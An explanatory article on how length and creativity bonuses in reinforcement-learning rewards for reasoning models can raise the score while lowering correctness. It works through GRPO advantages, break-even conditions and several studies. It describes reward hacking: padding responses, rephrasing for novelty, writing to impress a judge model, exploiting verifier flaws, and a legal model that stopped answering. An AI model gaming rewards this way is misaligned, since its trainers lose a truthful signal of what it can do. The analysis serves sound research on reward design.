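# How length and creativity bonuses distort a correctness reward in reasoning models

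## How reasoning models are trained, and why designers add a bonus

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. In mathematics and programming, the program can check the answer itself, and the score from that check is the correctness reward. Some designers add a bonus, which rewards some other property of the response. A length bonus grows with the amount of text, and a creativity bonus rewards reasoning that a judge rates as creative or that scores as novel, rare or different on some measure. Designers add these bonuses hoping to get more correct answers, but training maximises the combined score, and a model can raise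 that score through the bonus without solving any more problems.

### Tokens, verifiers and the token limit

Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. For each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software randomly draws one according to those probabilities, so the same model can answer the same question differently on each attempt. A reasoning model writes step-by-step text, called the chain of thought, before its final answer.

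A verifier is a program or model that decides whether the final answer is correct. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For maths problems, the model had to write its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, and a rule compared it with a reference answer, returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. It also avoided learned reward models on reasoning tasks because it had found that large-scale training tends to exploit their errors. An answer-matching rule does not check the chain of thought, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

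Long responses use a lot of memory and computing time, so developers set a token limit. A response that reaches the limit stops, often in the middle of a calculation. It has no final answer for the verifier to match, so it scores 0 however good the reasoning was. The completion rate is the share of responses that finish before the limit. DeepSeek set the limit at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps of its R1-Zero model, then doubled it to 65,536. Accuracy and response length jumped at that step.

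### One training step

One example problem in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (Ye, Pham and colleagues, 2025) is to find the probability that a positive three-digit whole number ending in 0 is divisible by 4. The answer is 1/2, because such a number is divisible by 4 exactly when its tens digit is even.

A widely used training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It starts by sampling a group of responses to the same problem from the current model. Say there are eight, of which two end in 1/2 and six end in something else, such as 2/9. The verifier gives the two correct responses a reward of 1 and the six wrong ones a reward of 0. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that response did than its group:

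A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, G is the number of responses in the group, and std is the standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight had been correct, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so GRPO reinforces a correct response more strongly when correct responses are rarer in the group.

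The step ends with an update to the model's weights that raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. A larger advantage has a stronger effect. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour along with the reasoning that solved the problem. A clipping rule removes the gain in the training objective from very large changes in probability in a single update. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step and ran 10,400 steps.

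An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), compares the reward with a prediction made by a second network, the value model, from the text written so far. When developers apply PPO to language models, they usually also subtract a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty from the reward at every token. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. GRPO has no value model, and its standard version puts the KL penalty in the loss, the quantity that the weight update minimises, rather than in the reward, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

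### pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers measure the result on problems the model did not train on. They usually report pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems. During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct is pass@k. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, and the samples are independent, then

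pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.25 and k = 8 this comes to about 90%. Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@8 scores. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on both measures. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@8 is above 99%. The second model solves more problems when given several attempts, but a user who asks once is no better off. A high pass@k is also little help to such a user unless there is some way to pick out the correct answer. Majority voting is a separate measure that takes the most common answer among several samples and needs no answer key to choose it. With majority voting, R1-Zero reached 86.7% on the same examination.

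The same formula gives the chance that a training group contains a success. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 contains at least one correct response only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of groups, every reward is 0 and so equals the group mean, which makes the numerator of every advantage 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes in its account of GRPO. All 16 advantages are therefore 0, and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward on that problem. The same happens when every response is correct, but in that case the model has less left to learn.

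### The composite reward

Ye and Pham's group, from Microsoft and three American universities, built their training method around a bonus, which they named an exploration reward. The model trains on a composite reward, a single number that mixes correctness with the bonus:

R = α · (correct) + (1 − α) · (bonus)

The term "correct" is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues recommended tuning α and decaying it during training, but for simplicity they held it at 0.8, so most of the reward came from the verifier.

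The designers tried two bonuses. The length bonus was −C/L, where L is the number of tokens in the response and C is a constant, set at 1,000. A 500-token response scores −2 and a 4,000-token response scores −0.25, so the bonus is always negative but approaches zero as the response grows. For the creativity bonus, OpenAI's GPT-4o model graded each response's effort and creativity from 0 to 1, under instructions to ignore whether the answer was correct. The designers deliberately made both bonuses independent of correctness because they wanted to reward habits such as backtracking and trying a different method, which on hard problems would mostly appear in failed attempts.

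Their first reason for the bonus is that every attempt in a group can fail. Early in training the verifier's signal is "very sparse", and the bonus supplies "a dense signal guiding the model towards longer and better reasoning trajectories". Their experiments used PPO, where the problem is slightly different because once the value model has learned to predict failure, another failure adds little training signal. With the bonus, wrong answers can earn different rewards. A failed attempt that explored three approaches can score higher than one that stopped after a line, so training moves the model towards the first kind, which its designers expect to succeed more often in the long run.

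*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to stop answers from growing too long, but its analysis also applies to length bonuses. It shows that a length term added to the reward enters the advantage with a fixed weight and can contribute even when correctness hardly separates the responses in a group. Designers want this when a model is stuck, but it also means that when every answer is wrong, the bonus alone determines which wrong answer training reinforces.

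The second reason for adding a length bonus is to offset the KL penalty. In PPO, the composite reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty applies to every token. Ye and colleagues wrote the expected total as the expected composite reward minus β times the sum of the KL divergences at each token, where β sets the strength of the penalty. None of those divergences can be negative, so a longer response generally accumulates a larger penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the average divergence is 0.01 per token and that β is 0.05, their starting value in training. The penalty is then 0.25 for a 500-token response and 1.0 for a 2,000-token response, which would cancel a correctness reward of 1.

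*DeepSeek-R1* also observes that PPO's per-token KL penalty may implicitly penalize length and so stop responses from growing. DeepSeek instead used GRPO with the KL term in the loss, gave that term a small weight of 0.001, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model never had to stay close to its starting point. Some recent work drops the term altogether, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics. The second reason therefore applies only to certain training recipes. Without a per-token KL penalty, a length bonus has nothing to offset and simply rewards length.

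Models also don't always need a bonus to learn to reason at length. R1-Zero's reward had no length bonus, only a term for correctness and an equally weighted term for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, yet its responses grew steadily longer over training. But R1-Zero had advantages that smaller projects lack. Its base model had 671 billion parameters, against 8 billion and 32 billion for the main models that Ye and colleagues trained, and DeepSeek acknowledged that the base model had already seen a large amount of worked reasoning in its original training data. A weaker model may fail every attempt in a group far more often, so the sparse-signal argument is stronger for such a model.

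Designers also add bonuses for reasons unrelated to correctness. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For the R1 model that followed, DeepSeek added a term to the reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. The term slightly lowered performance in a comparison run, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the text easier to read. A similar loss is harder to defend for length and creativity bonuses, because their designers present them as a way to get more correct answers.

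### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone rewards in place of the thing they want. The standard warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In a 1975 paper, the economist Charles Goodhart examined the troubled aftermath of a new approach to managing money and credit that the British authorities had adopted in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management*, in its reprint (Goodhart, 1984), states the general lesson that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The later and better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

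The Bank of England's *Financial change and broad money*, from 1986, describes how such a policy worked out. The Bank had targeted money supply growth because it believed this had a fairly predictable relationship with income growth. Broad money, a wide measure that includes bank deposits, often grew faster than the Bank intended. The authorities redefined the targeted measures from time to time, raised some target ranges and suspended others.

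In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) apply the law to machine learning, using an exam as an example. Marks normally reflect knowledge of the subject, but a student under enough pressure to score well may cheat, which raises the mark without adding knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the law predicts that pursuing a proxy reward at first improves performance on the true reward, and past some point reduces it. The researchers tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated environments and found such a drop in 19.3% of their experiments.

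In *Lecture 9* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert distinguishes over-optimising a proxy from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that over-optimises a proxy does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, and the problem is the choice of measure.

Even the correctness reward is a proxy, because it treats a matching final answer as a sign of sound reasoning. But on a maths problem with a single numerical answer, it is hard to match the answer repeatedly without solving the problem. Token count is a much looser proxy for effort, because a model can double the length of a response by repeating itself.

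## What counts as a Goodhart distortion

Rewarding a loose proxy does not always do harm. A model that writes twice as much may solve more problems than before, or fewer, and a rising reward does not show which. A training run with a bonus shows a Goodhart distortion when all four of these hold:

- The mean bonus rises as training proceeds.
- The mean composite reward rises too.
- Correctness on held-out problems, measured as pass@1, falls.
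- Correctness does not fall in this way in an outcome-only run, which uses the same model, problems, token limit and number of steps but no bonus.

The fall can come late in training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models against a proxy reward model and judged the results with a larger "gold" model that stood in for human raters. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss such a fall, so it makes sense to measure from the best earlier checkpoint. The best of many noisy scores is partly luck, which can exaggerate the fall, so the outcome-only run needs to be measured the same way.

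In a weaker form of the distortion, the bonus, the composite reward and correctness all rise, but correctness rises by less than in the outcome-only run.

### Why a study needs the control

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) give an example of the weaker form in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*. They trained each of three models twice with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, once on correctness alone and once with an added bonus for novel responses. The table shows mean pass@1 over five maths benchmarks, in per cent.

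| Model | Before training | Outcome-only run | Run with novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.42 | 45.63 | 45.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.06 | 62.58 | 62.20 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 27.95 | 29.63 | 29.21 |

Compared with the control in the middle column, the bonus lowered scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points. Without that column, the bonus would appear to have raised them by 1.1 to 1.7 points. Differences this small would mean little for one model, but scores fell in all three, and in further runs with three random seeds and several bonus weights.

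An accuracy gain measured without a control can have very little to do with the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on random tokens in place of questions, preceded by an ordinary instruction to solve a maths problem, and rewarded it at random. Its accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B similarly gained 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true ones. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards again helped that model but did little for a Llama model, or harmed it. One suspected reason is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of each problem's text, it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, so held-out problems should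 be newer than the model's original training data.

Drops in accuracy also need a control. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes runs that cut responses off at a token limit and counted the truncated ones as wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, accuracy on AIME problems dropped by 4.1 points. If the trainers had also added a creativity bonus, they could easily have blamed the bonus for that drop.

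The same bonus can help on one task and hurt on another. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The bonus improved results on Countdown, a number puzzle, but did worse than standard GRPO on MATH-500. The paper's explanation is that variety helps when a problem has many different correct solutions.

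Other papers define reward hacking differently. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the true reward. They proved that almost no proxy meets this condition when the model's behaviour is unrestricted, so nearly every bonus could in principle lower the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, count reward hacking only when the trained model earns a lower true reward than a base policy, such as the model before optimisation. If the base is the model before training, none of Punjwani and Goldblum's three novelty runs counts as hacking on maths, because all three scored higher after training than before. The comparison with an outcome-only run is stricter, and it suits a designer deciding whether to add a bonus, since the alternative is to train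 without one.

### Hard cases

Pass@1 sometimes falls while pass@k rises. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a small maths model to maximise pass@8 directly. Over five runs, average pass@8 on held-out problems rose from 83.80% to 85.45%, while average pass@1 fell from 70.07% to 67.67%. Their explanation starts with the weight each problem gets in training, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), where p is the probability that the model solves it. With k = 8, a problem solved 10% of the time gets a weight of about 3.8, and one solved 90% of the time gets 0.0000008. Training therefore focuses almost entirely on hard problems, and because all problems share the same model parameters, an update that helps with those can damage performance on easy ones.

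This was not a Goodhart distortion, because there was no bonus and pass@8 was the stated goal. The same numbers would be a Goodhart distortion if a creativity bonus had produced them, unless the designer had planned from the start to sample several answers and had a reliable way to pick the right one.

A length bonus can also lower accuracy simply because longer responses hit the token limit. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy was 51.55% with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59.2% of responses, and 92.04% with a limit of 512 tokens, which cut off 3.0%. If a bonus pushes responses past the limit, this still counts as a distortion at that limit, because the user gets no answer. But the drop in accuracy may not mean that the model reasons worse, so the trainer should test again with a higher limit.

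*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports such a test. Accuracy had dropped for models with very long responses, and it still dropped when the researchers doubled the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The share of cut-off responses hardly changed. The paper concludes that truncation was not the main cause, which goes a little too far, because some of the lost accuracy may still come from responses that never finish, even at the higher limit.

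Some designers accept lower accuracy on purpose. The 8,192-token limit lowered AIME accuracy by 4.1 points but improved token efficiency by 71%, and many companies would accept that. A loss the designer knowingly accepts doesn't count as a distortion, but the designer has to state before training how much accuracy they are willing to lose. Otherwise, any bad result could be passed off as deliberate.

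If the model learns to exploit flaws in the verifier, the correctness reward rises without more correct answers. This is a Goodhart effect in the correctness reward itself, and it can also occur in an outcome-only run. A novelty bonus might make it worse because it rewards unusual text, and a model can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the text that triggers it. Scoring the held-out problems with the same faulty verifier would hide the effect, so the final test needs a different checker.

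Growth in response length counts as a Goodhart distortion only if it exceeds the growth in a control trained without the length bonus and correctness suffers. Growth alone is not enough, because R1-Zero's responses grew with no length bonus.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart effects into four kinds by what breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

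In a regressional effect, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing high proxy values also selects for noise. Gao and colleagues worked out the size of the effect when the goal X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed. Each extra point on the proxy then brings, on average, this much of the goal:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the two variances are equal, the goal rises by half a point for each point on the proxy. The fraction is never negative, so this effect cannot make correctness fall, but it can produce the weaker form because some of the training goes into selecting noise. This result depends on very large gaps between proxy and goal being rare enough. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that when they are not, pushing the proxy further can harm the goal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*,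 a response to an earlier version of the four categories, objects that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about, which is a good reason to report the weaker form separately.

Extremal effects happen when training pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. This category fits length bonuses best. Gao and colleagues give the example that longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the reward model's training data, but no better beyond it. The token limit is an especially sharp case, because below the limit another hundred tokens may help the model find a mistake, but a response that reaches the limit scores 0.

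Causal Goodhart effects arise when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Long responses may often be correct because careful checking takes many tokens and catches errors. If a trainer rewards length itself, the model can add tokens without checking anything. Creativity bonuses can have the same problem. A new method usually comes with new wording, but Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a model may only rephrase the same solution, which raises measured diversity without improving pass@k.

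The adversarial kind involves an agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. A creativity score from a judge model is the bonus that most closely matches this kind, because a model can write text to impress the judge. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for such strategies, but in their 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues treat manipulating a judge as one of the main classes of reward hacking. A length bonus can go wrong without any scheming, because GRPO reinforces the longer responses whether or not the model aims for length.

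### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. They turned off its thinking mode, so it wrote a short analysis and then its answer. Training ran for 476 steps, with eight responses per question and a limit of 256 tokens.

The reward was a weighted sum of three surface features: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the number of words (0.3). The researchers scored each feature relative to the untrained model's typical output and capped the score at three standard deviations. They logged correctness during training but did not include it in the reward.

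The smoothed reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the logged measure of correctness stayed close to zero. The results on 320 held-out questions follow.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy among answered questions | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
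| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107.1 | 193.4 |

Overall accuracy is the share of questions answered (the format rate) multiplied by the accuracy among those answers. It was 0.900 × 0.556 = 0.500 before training and 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072 after. If only the format rate had changed, overall accuracy would have been 0.109 × 0.556 = 0.061, so the 0.791 drop in the format rate accounts for the whole fall in overall accuracy.

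This is only thin evidence that the model could still answer the questions and had merely stopped doing so. The 0.657 is based on about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 79%, and on a smaller test set the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, or one correct out of five. The mix of questions also changed. Two of the 16 tasks accounted for 18 of the answers the model still gave, and its accuracy on those two tasks together was 66% before training and 67% after. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from which questions the model still answered. The model also had little ability to lose, since 55.6% on yes-or-no questions is not far above guessing.

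Many responses probably lacked an answer because they reached the 256-token limit first. The prompt told the model to put its answer last, and the length reward favored longer responses up to about 308 words, which is more than fits in 256 tokens. Responses averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and 250 in its second half. Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under their reward, but it mostly restates that the reward ignores answers. Two responses with the same surface features earn the same reward whether or not they contain an answer, so the proof shows no incentive to leave the answer out of a long response. The token limit creates one, because the answer line takes up space that could hold more rewarded text. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot separate a learned habit of not answering from answers that the limit cut off. Running the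 trained model again with a larger limit would distinguish the two, but they left that for later.

The study's result does not meet the full definition of a Goodhart distortion, because the study used one random seed, had no outcome-only run, and rewarded only bonuses, with no correctness term. It shows how badly surface rewards can go wrong on their own, but not what happens when they are a small part of a composite reward. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a correct short answer would need a correctness reward of more than about 2 to outscore the average late-training response, since a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their reward and that average was about 1.0. They also suggest putting the answer first and capping the length reward below the token limit.

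### What a trainer should log

The trainer should log each reward term separately, because their sum can rise while correctness falls. For example, Ye and colleagues' formula puts a weight of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on a length bonus of −1,000/L, where L is the response length in tokens. If every response grows from 500 to 2,000 tokens while accuracy falls from 50% to 30%, the composite reward rises from 0 to 0.14.

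Held-out accuracy needs its own curve for both the bonus run and the outcome-only run, with both pass@1 and pass@k reported. A metric built from the rewarded features cannot replace it. Sahoo and Shenk designed a "Confidence Theater Score" to detect responses that only looked expert, but it depended almost entirely on length. After training, the score was near its maximum for nearly every response, so it no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

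Accuracy should be reported with the completion rate and the accuracy among finished responses. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) plots all three for a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Training accuracy rose during the first 100 steps mainly because fewer responses hit the length limit. Finished responses became more accurate only after that. Accuracy among finished responses can mislead on its own, since responses to easier problems may be more likely to finish.

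Repetition is the fourth thing to measure, because it is the easiest way to earn a length bonus. One measure divides the number of distinct four-token sequences in a response by the total number. If a model writes a response with no repeated sequences and then repeats it once in full, the ratio drops from 1 to about 0.5. Punjwani and Goldblum use a similar ratio across several responses to the same problem, where a low value can also mean that the responses resemble each other. To detect padding, a trainer should compute the ratio within each response.

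## Why adding a bonus changes what training favours

Logging each reward term reveals a Goodhart distortion once it has begun. A trainer can predict some distortions before they begin, because the composite reward formula determines how much accuracy a model can lose in exchange for a larger bonus and still score higher.

### The break-even point

Suppose that a change in how a model writes raises its average bonus by Δb and lowers its chance of a correct answer by Δp. Under the composite reward that Ye and colleagues used, the change adds (1 − α)Δb to the expected reward and subtracts αΔp. Training therefore favours it when

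(1 − α)Δb > αΔp

They set α to 0.8, so a full point of bonus is worth 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points of accuracy. Their length bonus was −1,000/L for a response of L tokens, so each doubling in length is worth a specific gain in accuracy.

| Change in length (tokens) | Change in bonus | Accuracy the model can lose before the change stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 1,000 | +1.00 | 25 points |
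| 1,000 to 2,000 | +0.50 | 12.5 points |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | +0.25 | 6.25 points |

Each doubling of length adds half as much reward as the one before because the length bonus levels off as responses grow. If the bonus were proportional to length, each doubling would add twice as much as the one before. The creativity bonus ran from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.4 in the judge's score added as much reward as a 10-point rise in accuracy.

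A length bonus is most likely to distort training on hard problems, which are also the ones for which designers most want a bonus. A model that rarely solves a problem has little accuracy to lose. If it solves one 10% of the time in 1,000 tokens, it earns more reward on average by writing 2,000 tokens, even if it never solves that problem again. Ye and colleagues capped responses at 4,096 tokens in training. If a response that hits the cap still earns its length bonus, rambling to the cap without answering earns more reward on average than a 1,000-token attempt whose chance of success is below about 19%.

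Longer responses may be more accurate, in which case Δp is negative and both terms reward the same change. A length bonus conflicts with correctness only beyond the length at which more text stops helping, and the inequality can't be used to find that length. It also describes only what training would favour if the model tried it, since reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes shows it.

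The exact figures also leave out the KL penalty, which in Ye and colleagues' runs charged for every token. If the change raises the summed KL divergence by ΔK, the condition becomes

(1 − α)Δb > αΔp + βΔK

Going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens increases the bonus by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With β at 0.05 and an average divergence of 0.01 per token, the illustrative value used earlier, the extra 1,000 tokens add 0.5 to the penalty. The longer response would then score lower even with no drop in accuracy. The bonus outweighs the penalty for this doubling only if the average divergence stays below 0.002 per token, and for the next doubling only if it stays below 0.0005. At the start of reinforcement learning the divergence is zero, because the model and its reference copy are identical. The bonus therefore favours length most strongly early on, and the penalty offsets more of this effect as the model changes,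 so the 12.5 points are best read as an upper limit.

Ye and colleagues also normalised their rewards, rescaling them to a standard spread. Rescaling the composite reward preserves the relative weight of the bonus and correctness, but changes the size of both compared with the KL penalty. Rescaling each term separately before adding them would change their relative weight.

### Groups in which every answer is wrong, or every answer is right

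Giving the bonus a very small weight can fail to limit its effect under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Take four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and a length bonus equal to a weight w times the length. The correctness reward is 0 for all four, so the bonus is the only thing that differs, and w cancels:

A_i = (w·L_i − w·mean(L)) / (w·std(L)) = (L_i − mean(L)) / std(L)

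The mean length is 2,500 and the standard deviation is about 1,118, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, however large or small w is. The size of the gaps cancels too, so wrong answers of 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003 tokens would get the same four advantages. In the earlier example, with two successes out of eight, each correct response had an advantage of 1.73, so a bonus meant only as a slight tie-breaker can influence training almost as strongly as a correct answer.

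The same thing happens when all four answers are right, since adding 1 to every reward changes neither the differences between them nor the standard deviation. The longest correct answer then gets 1.34 and the shortest gets −1.34.

The division does preserve the shape of the bonus. With −1,000/L in place of a proportional bonus, the four advantages would be −1.65, 0.07, 0.64 and 0.93. Training would then mainly discourage the shortest response, and the reward for going from 3,000 to 4,000 tokens would be modest.

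How often this matters depends on how hard the problems are for the model. When a model solves a problem 5% or 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight answers are all wrong or all correct. When it solves the problem half the time, fewer than 1% are. As a model improves, more of its training problems become easy for it, so more groups are all correct and only the bonus distinguishes their answers.

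A single correct answer restores most of the intended balance. Suppose the 1,000-token answer is right and receives a correctness reward of 1, and the bonus adds 0.01 per thousand tokens. The advantages become 1.73, −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55. The gap in advantage between the 2,000-token and 4,000-token answers shrinks from 1.79 to 0.05, because the correct answer accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation.

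The cancellation has other limits. Because of the small constant in the denominator, an extremely small weight does weaken the bonus. Ye and colleagues used PPO, which does not compare responses within a group, so the argument doesn't apply to their runs. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *GDPO* that some GRPO variants, including the one DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model, drop the division. The advantage is then w(L_i − mean(L)), so a small weight has a small effect.

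A trainer can also discard uniform groups, as the DAPO variant of GRPO does, provided the filter checks correctness rather than the composite reward. But this filter removes the groups in which every attempt fails, which the bonus was meant to help with.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, found a related fault in how GRPO handles several rewards. Trainers usually add the rewards together and then normalise the total, so different combinations of rewards can produce identical advantages.

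Liu and colleagues' simplest case has two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. Suppose the first reward is for correctness and the second is a bonus. If one response is correct and earns the bonus while the other does neither, the totals are 2 and 0. If both responses are wrong and only one earns the bonus, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO assigns advantages of 0.71 and −0.71 in both cases. (Liu and colleagues divide by n − 1 in the standard deviation. The formula used above would give 1 and −1.) GRPO therefore reinforces a wrong answer that earns the bonus as strongly as a correct answer that earns it.

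Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. The first group now gets 1.41 and −1.41, while the second still gets 0.71 and −0.71. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in the batch together to keep their overall size stable.

GDPO also normalises each reward before multiplying it by its weight, so the weight no longer cancels within a group of wrong answers. With a weight of 0.01, the longest of the four wrong answers would get an advantage of about 0.013 before the rescaling. The rescaling restores the advantage to its full size only if nearly every group in the batch is all correct or all wrong.

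One example in the GDPO paper is wrong. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages when two of three responses are correct and only the wrong one earns the bonus. All three totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are all 0. With equal weights, GDPO's are too, because the normalised correctness rewards (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15) and the normalised bonuses (−0.58, −0.58 and 1.15) cancel out. The model therefore learns nothing from the two correct answers under either method. Unequal weights fix this in both methods.

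The maths experiments trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems, generating 16 responses to each problem in a batch. The second reward was 1 for any response of up to 4,000 tokens, so it favoured short responses. The results show how an easy reward competes with a hard one, but they don't show what a bonus for longer text does. Accuracy on AIME problems, in per cent, was as follows.

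| Model | Before training | Trained with GRPO | Trained with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

On AIME, all three models lost less accuracy under GDPO than under GRPO, but all did worse than before training. On the four other benchmarks, GDPO always scored higher than GRPO with the smallest model, but only about half the time with the other two. The training curves for the smallest model show length competing with correctness. Under both methods, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The maths experiments had no outcome-only run, so they can't show how much the length reward reduced accuracy.

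Liu and colleagues then lowered the weight of the length reward on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight of correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over 4,000 tokens by at most 1.3 points. That share clearly rose only at 0.25. Cancellation of the weight cannot fully explain this, because GDPO, where the weight does not cancel, showed the same pattern.

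Liu and colleagues' explanation is that models learn to get whichever reward is easier to obtain. Under the break-even condition, with a weight of 0.5, cutting a response to under 4,000 tokens raises the expected reward unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Probably few problems are that sensitive to length. With a weight of 0.25, the threshold is 25 points, which more problems are likely to exceed.

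They also tested the simpler remedy of dropping the division, on a task where a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools. The model received one reward for the correct call and another for the right output format. Over five runs, standard GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time and GDPO 81%. GRPO without the division produced it 0% of the time, although its correctness reward in training matched GDPO's. Restoring the true weights can therefore leave the second reward too weak to have any effect. That is a failure when the second reward is for format, but it might be welcome to a designer worried about a length bonus.

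### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Reinforcement learning researchers studied added rewards, a practice they call reward shaping, long before reasoning models existed. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policy is optimal. A policy is a learner's rule for choosing an action in each state. For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

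The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ye and colleagues set it to 1, so that all tokens count equally. Whatever Φ is, adding F at every step leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 1 it is easy to see why a learner can't farm this reward by going round in circles. Each gain in potential on the way up becomes an equal loss on the way back down.

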